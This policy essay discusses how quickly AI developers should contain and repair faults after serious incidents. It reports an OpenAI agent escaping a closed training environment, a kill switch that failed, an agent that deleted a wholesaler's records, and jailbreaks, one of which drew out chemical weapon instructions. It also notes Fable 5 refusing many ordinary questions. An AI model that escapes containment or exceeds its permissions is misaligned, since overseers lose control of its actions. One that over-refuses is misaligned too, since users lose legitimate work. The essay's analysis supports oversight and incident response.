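On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's own report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first contacted an outside service successfully, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

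This was a single training run on systems that OpenAI controlled. A deployed model is harder to stop because large models run in data centres around the world, and the developer may not control all of them. The service is also designed to keep running if one site fails. Willison's log gives some idea of how long a shutdown can take, but it covers only one user's access and does not show how much of the four and a half hours Anthropic spent reading the order and deciding what to do.

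An automatic stop resembles an emergency generator, because both can break without anyone noticing until they are needed. The only way to find out is to test them. Suppose a stop mechanism breaks at random r times a year on average, perhaps because someone changes the software around it, and engineers test it every T years and repair it immediately if it fails. The share of time it is broken is

1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

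which is about rT/2 when tests are frequent. If the mechanism breaks once a year, a yearly test leaves it broken 37% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 4% and weekly tests to 1%. These figures assume that the test would reveal any fault, so engineers have to stop a real run, or a realistic copy of one, and measure the time until the last process ends. An executive order that California's governor signed on 18 September tells state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works.

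People can also back up a machine, but they must be able to act quickly. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that it was building fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Until then, it relied on staff, who had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Eighteen days later, a staff member acknowledged the alert in about three minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours. A time limit on the decision helps little unless staff also have a manual stop they have practised using.

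### Conditions for return to service

The US government's published conditions for Anthropic were mostly promises about future conduct. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and later models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. None of the three commitments required Fable 5 to achieve a particular test result. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, but that figure covers only the reported method.

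The repair made little difference to safety if the bypass exposed only abilities that weaker models already had. If the bypass opened the model's full hacking abilities, officials needed to know whether similar methods still worked, and a 99% success rate against one method does not show whether they did.

After the repair, Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks on a software-engineering benchmark, about 10 points less than in June, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost roughly half its lead. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to the weaker model, and found that scores on other professional work hardly changed. Before the suspension, Fable 5 had already refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Even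 after Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards in August, the model passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable one.

After the September escape, OpenAI set itself conditions that were closer to a test. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the protections. It also said it would not resume training the model involved. The red-teaming matters because OpenAI had already strengthened its test environments after the Hugging Face attack, announcing the changes on 18 August, and an agent got out through a different weakness a month later. However, OpenAI itself decides when it has met both conditions.

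A model can also be put back into use only partially. In a separate case, OpenAI took a model out of internal use and then restored limited access with new evaluations and monitoring, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI said that the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. Mythos 5 also returned only to listed organisations, but the government did not say what it would have to observe before letting others back in.

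Aviation authorities ask for more, and kept the Boeing 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months until its software and pilot training had changed. AI developers can run many tests much faster, so a demanding standard need not keep a model out of use for long. For Fable 5, the Commerce Department could have asked CAISI to try the reported method and variants that Anthropic had not seen, and to measure how many harmless requests the new classifier blocked. It could then have let Fable 5 return to a small share of users first, and stated what result would lead to another withdrawal. Anthropic could have started work on those tests on 13 June if the order had listed them. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Publishing the conditions for return would address part of that complaint and let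 the next developer know what it has to prove.

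## Should developers face a fixed deadline after one serious incident?

Anthropic and the US government settled by phone and letter how quickly Fable 5 had to go offline and when it could return. A law could set such limits in advance for every developer. A short, binding deadline to contain a fault is much easier to justify than a fixed deadline to repair it.

### The argument for a deadline

The argument for a binding deadline has four premises:

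1. One serious incident can reveal a fault that every copy of a component shares.
2. People go on using the other copies, so each day of delay adds to the expected harm.
3. The developer gains from delay, because it keeps its revenue while other people bear most of the harm.
4. A regulator can set a limit that developers are able to meet and officials are able to enforce.

If all four premises are true, a well-chosen deadline will prevent harm that developers would otherwise allow. A premise can be true for one deadline and false for another. For example, a regulator may know how long it takes to switch off a tool but not how long it takes to retrain a model.

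### One event may be chance

A regulator that acts after every first incident will sometimes restrict a sound component. After one failure in 10,000 uses, the probability that a component is defective can be 79% or only 4%, depending on how common such defects are.

But restricting the component can be worthwhile even if the incident was probably bad luck. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has a defect that causes a $10 million loss every five days, and that restricting the agent costs its users $100,000 a day. Leaving it unrestricted has an expected cost of $400,000 a day, four times as much as restricting it. If the chance were 2%, the expected cost would be $40,000 a day and the restriction would not be worthwhile. The objection is therefore weaker against a temporary restriction, which the developer can end by showing that the defect is absent, than against a permanent one.

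Which incidents start the deadline also matters. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before release. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose certain grave risks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, then finds that the model has guided a non-expert through an attack on a substation. That one event refutes the claim. Claims about frequency are harder to refute, because an early failure can occur even when the claimed rate is correct. For example, a component that fails on average once in 10 million sessions has about a 10% chance of failing in its first million.

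Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible and suggests that a government agency could review each case before release. He does not specify how strongly an event must count against a claim.

### Attackers can change models and learn from disclosure

Continued use clearly adds to the harm from accidents, but restricting one model after deliberate misuse may only send attackers to another. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. A deadline that applied only to the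 developer that had the incident could remove a well-protected model while less protected ones stayed available.

Ortega's answer is a power to order improvements at all relevant developers, much as an airworthiness directive applies to every operator of an aircraft type. The objection also applies only to misuse, because a wholesaler whose agent deleted its records has no reason to look for another agent that does the same.

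A deadline also produces reports and visible changes that attackers can learn from. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build working attacks from public vulnerability reports or security patches. With ordinary software, they can use these attacks on customers who have not yet installed the patch. The risk is smaller with a hosted model, because the developer can change it for all users at once and publish the details afterwards.

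Fixing or withdrawing one company's model does not remove the risk if the same jailbreak works on other companies' models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then keep the method secret for a limited period while the developers fix the problem. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. A regulator could enforce a deadline during the secrecy period and publish the details when that period ends.

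### Developers gain from delay, but penalties discourage reporting

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that restricts its own model risks legal claims and damage to its reputation and revenue, and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report from experience that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging such reports. The two have an interest in better treatment for researchers, and a company could also fail to respond because its safety team is overworked.

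The incidents with known dates reflect better on developers. Most developers began containing the problem within hours of noticing it, and the long delays came before they noticed. A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of the problem would therefore limit a stage that is usually short already, and would give developers a reason to look less hard for problems.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine US industries and found that few systems serve both learning and punishment, because people report less when they fear a fine. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Aviation separates the two purposes. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system that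 has received more than two million reports since 1975, and the FAA generally cannot use them for enforcement. A US railway system modeled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so the design does not guarantee participation. Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would share information as readily as airlines.

Penalties can also work. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. Vague definitions cause similar trouble. US carmakers have denied that a problem was safety-related, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same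 problem.

A law could therefore combine a strict deadline for serious incidents with protection for reports of near misses. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends this division for reporting, with compulsory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. It warns that broad duties could discourage participation or flood the system with poor data. The law would also need to stop developers from delaying the deadline by not looking for incidents. It could require a minimum level of monitoring and start the deadline when the developer should have known of the incident, for instance when a researcher sends a credible report to the developer's published address.

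### Haste and the lack of accepted failure rates

Haste can produce bad repairs, as CrowdStrike's untested update showed. The risk may be greater with AI models, because Wei and Heim note that developers can often patch security flaws but may find safety faults harder to correct within the model. Some faults may have no clean repair. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the reported prompts worked on Fable 5 because they were ordinary defensive requests, so removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. In that case, a fixed repair date would force the developer either to damage a useful function or to break the law.

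These are good objections to a repair deadline but much weaker objections to a containment deadline. A US reactor licence limits how long the plant may run with a failed generator, but it doesn't limit how long the repair may take. An AI rule could similarly limit how long a faulty component may run before it is restricted or switched off, then give engineers as much time as they need to repair it.

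Aviation also has an agreed target for catastrophic failures, and AI does not. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the questions its members are still working on, and says that answering them "requires inclusive public discourse". But a regulator can limit the further incidents it will accept from one known fault without a general safety target. EASA's allowance also rests on a judgment about what the public would tolerate. The Forum's members would be subject to the limit, so someone accountable to the public should make that judgment for AI.

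Regulators also have less information and money than the companies they would supervise. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. A small staff can enforce a fixed deadline more easily than a limit that depends on a disputed estimate of risk.

### Four designs and the proposals so far

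| Design | Example in another field | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed number of days | CISA's usual two weeks under its 2021 directive | Easy to check | Too slow for some faults and too fast for others |
| Tiers by severity | CISA's 2026 periods of 3, 14 or 60 days | Urgent faults come first | Someone must assign the tier, and the developer wants a low one |
| Limit calculated from risk | EASA's reaction-time table | Accounts for both danger and use | One incident gives a very uncertain rate |
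| Restrict at once, repair when proved | Reactor licences | Does not reward a hasty repair | Customers lose service, and the restriction may last too long |

Most published proposals for AI set a deadline only for reporting. Ortega would require notice to a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures. He models this on rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, but sets no deadline for containment or improvements. One of his examples suggests why a single deadline would be hard to choose. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took until 1980 to produce new fire-safety rules.

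Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closer to proposing a repair deadline. Their clearinghouse would allow developers a "reasonable time to fix" and publish how long each model's repairs took. They say this would give regulators an institutional basis for mandatory timelines. Publishing repair times before setting deadlines is sensible, since regulators would otherwise have to guess how long repairs take. The bills before Congress would let officials suspend a model but would not set a repair date.

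A single deadline would be simple, and Congress or a regulator could adopt one quickly. But if the deadline were 15 days, a fleet with one serious incident every five days would have about three more before then, while a developer with a rare and subtle fault might release a poor repair to meet it.

### Anthropic's severity scale as an example of tiers

Tiers would let the deadline depend on the danger. Anthropic and its partners are developing a scale for safeguard bypasses, or jailbreaks, that shows how a regulator might sort cases. A jailbreak's total score on the four criteria described earlier (capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery) determines its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

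If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, staff can raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if the jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses, or if no repair is likely soon.

This last reason shows why tiers suit containment deadlines better than repair deadlines. If higher tiers had shorter repair deadlines, developers would have less time to fix a jailbreak because it is slow to fix. A shorter containment deadline makes sense for such a jailbreak, because a weakness that will stay open longer needs to be restricted sooner.

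A jailbreak's level can also change while the deadline is running. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone publishes it. Capability gain can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but today it would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A tiered rule would therefore need to specify when officials must rescore a case.

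Anthropic has promised a response time for only the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It says it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity", and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic itself confirms the severity, and the promise sets no time limit for confirming it or finishing the mitigations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the severity scale but warn that developers gain from understating severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand testing. They recommend letting researchers appeal to an independent expert.

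The Frontier Model Forum has since published a similar scale that scores each of four factors from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the scale's aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Neither scale would help with the invented wholesaler's deleted records, because nobody attacked the agent. Tiers for accidents would need other measures, such as how bad the harm is, whether it is reversible and how many users face the same risk.

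### An illustrative limit calculated from risk

A regulator could instead calculate the limit as EASA does for aircraft. In an invented example, an agent has had one serious incident in 10 million sessions, customers run 2 million sessions a day, and the regulator accepts an expected 0.1 further incidents, which is EASA's cap for a fleet.

days allowed = accepted further incidents ÷ (incidents per session × sessions per day)

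The best estimate of the rate is 1 in 10 million, or 0.2 incidents a day, so the fleet reaches the allowance in 12 hours. At the upper end of the 95% interval for a single event, the rate is 5.6 in 10 million and the limit is about 2 hours. At the lower end, the limit is about 20 days. If the developer cuts exposure by 95%, the 12-hour limit becomes 10 days and the 2-hour limit becomes about 2 days.

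The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Limit at the best estimate | Limit at the upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Exposure falls by 95% | 10 days | 2 days |
| Regulator accepts 1 further incident | 5 days | 22 hours |
| Regulator accepts 0.01 further incidents | 72 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Customers run 4 million sessions a day | 6 hours | 65 minutes |
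| A log search finds three earlier incidents | 3 hours | 70 minutes |
| Attackers share the method and the rate rises 100-fold | 7 minutes | 1 minute |

The allowance, meaning the expected number of further incidents a regulator will accept, is a policy choice, and the time limit is proportional to it. An official who accepts one further incident gives the developer ten times as long as an official who accepts 0.1 on the same evidence. The regulator should set the allowance before an incident, because the developer and its customers will press for a generous one afterwards.

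How much the restriction helps depends on how many dangerous sessions it stops. If the developer blocks 95% of all sessions but only half of the dangerous ones, the limit rises from 12 to 24 hours, not to 10 days. In the invented case, removing the permission to delete records would stop nearly all the dangerous actions and almost none of the ordinary work.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices the incident at once. If noticing takes three days, the expected number of further incidents across the fleet will already be 0.6, six times the allowance. A strict regulator would then allow no more time. In that situation, better monitoring would improve safety more than a more precise limit would.

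Twelve hours is enough to remove a tool or change a system prompt, but OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Ten days might be enough to train and test a targeted repair if good tests already exist, but after suspending Fable 5, Anthropic took 19 days to return it to service with a new classifier. Under these assumptions, the developer could usually contain the fault in time but would often miss the limit if it had to finish the repair.

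### Restrict at once, repair when proved

Under the fourth design, the developer must restrict a component soon after a serious incident and may restore full use only after showing that the repair works. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind. A company raises the number of requests its customers can make, and criminals use the extra capacity to run large numbers of agents. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, then lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers and improving its tracking.

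The first restriction could have a fixed deadline, such as 24 hours after the developer learns of the incident. Developers that acted promptly have mostly met that limit, so it would add little burden for them. It would matter more in cases like Grok's image tool, where the first restriction came one to two weeks after the first wave of abusive images. In the illustration, 24 hours at full use would still lead to 0.2 further expected incidents, twice the allowance, so the most dangerous cases would need a shorter limit.

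Temporary restrictions can become permanent if nobody sets an end date. The risk calculation can prevent this without a fixed repair date. With exposure down by 95%, the developer has 10 days to either prove a repair or restrict the component further. A 99% cut would give it 50 days from the start, and complete withdrawal would remove the time limit. The developer has a reason to finish the repair because it must restrict its product further to get each extension.

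Proving that a repair worked is difficult when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired agent fails less than once in 10 million sessions, the developer would need about 30 million sessions without a failure. This would take 15 days at full use, but 300 days if use were cut by 95%. A regulator would therefore have to accept targeted tests of the known trigger and similar cases, followed by a gradual return to full use.

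A developer that loses revenue every day will also be tempted to accept weak evidence that its repair works, so someone else should judge that evidence. O'Brien and colleagues list a ban on redeployment until an independent review as one possible response to an incident. The reviewer would need a deadline too, because a slow review could keep a repaired component out of use for months.

The design works only if the developer can restrict the component, and a developer cannot restrict weights that others have downloaded. Ortega leaves open-weight models to future research but suggests that whoever hosts such a model could be responsible for reporting incidents. A rule could also require hosts to restrict their own copies, though this would not affect people who run the model on their own computers.
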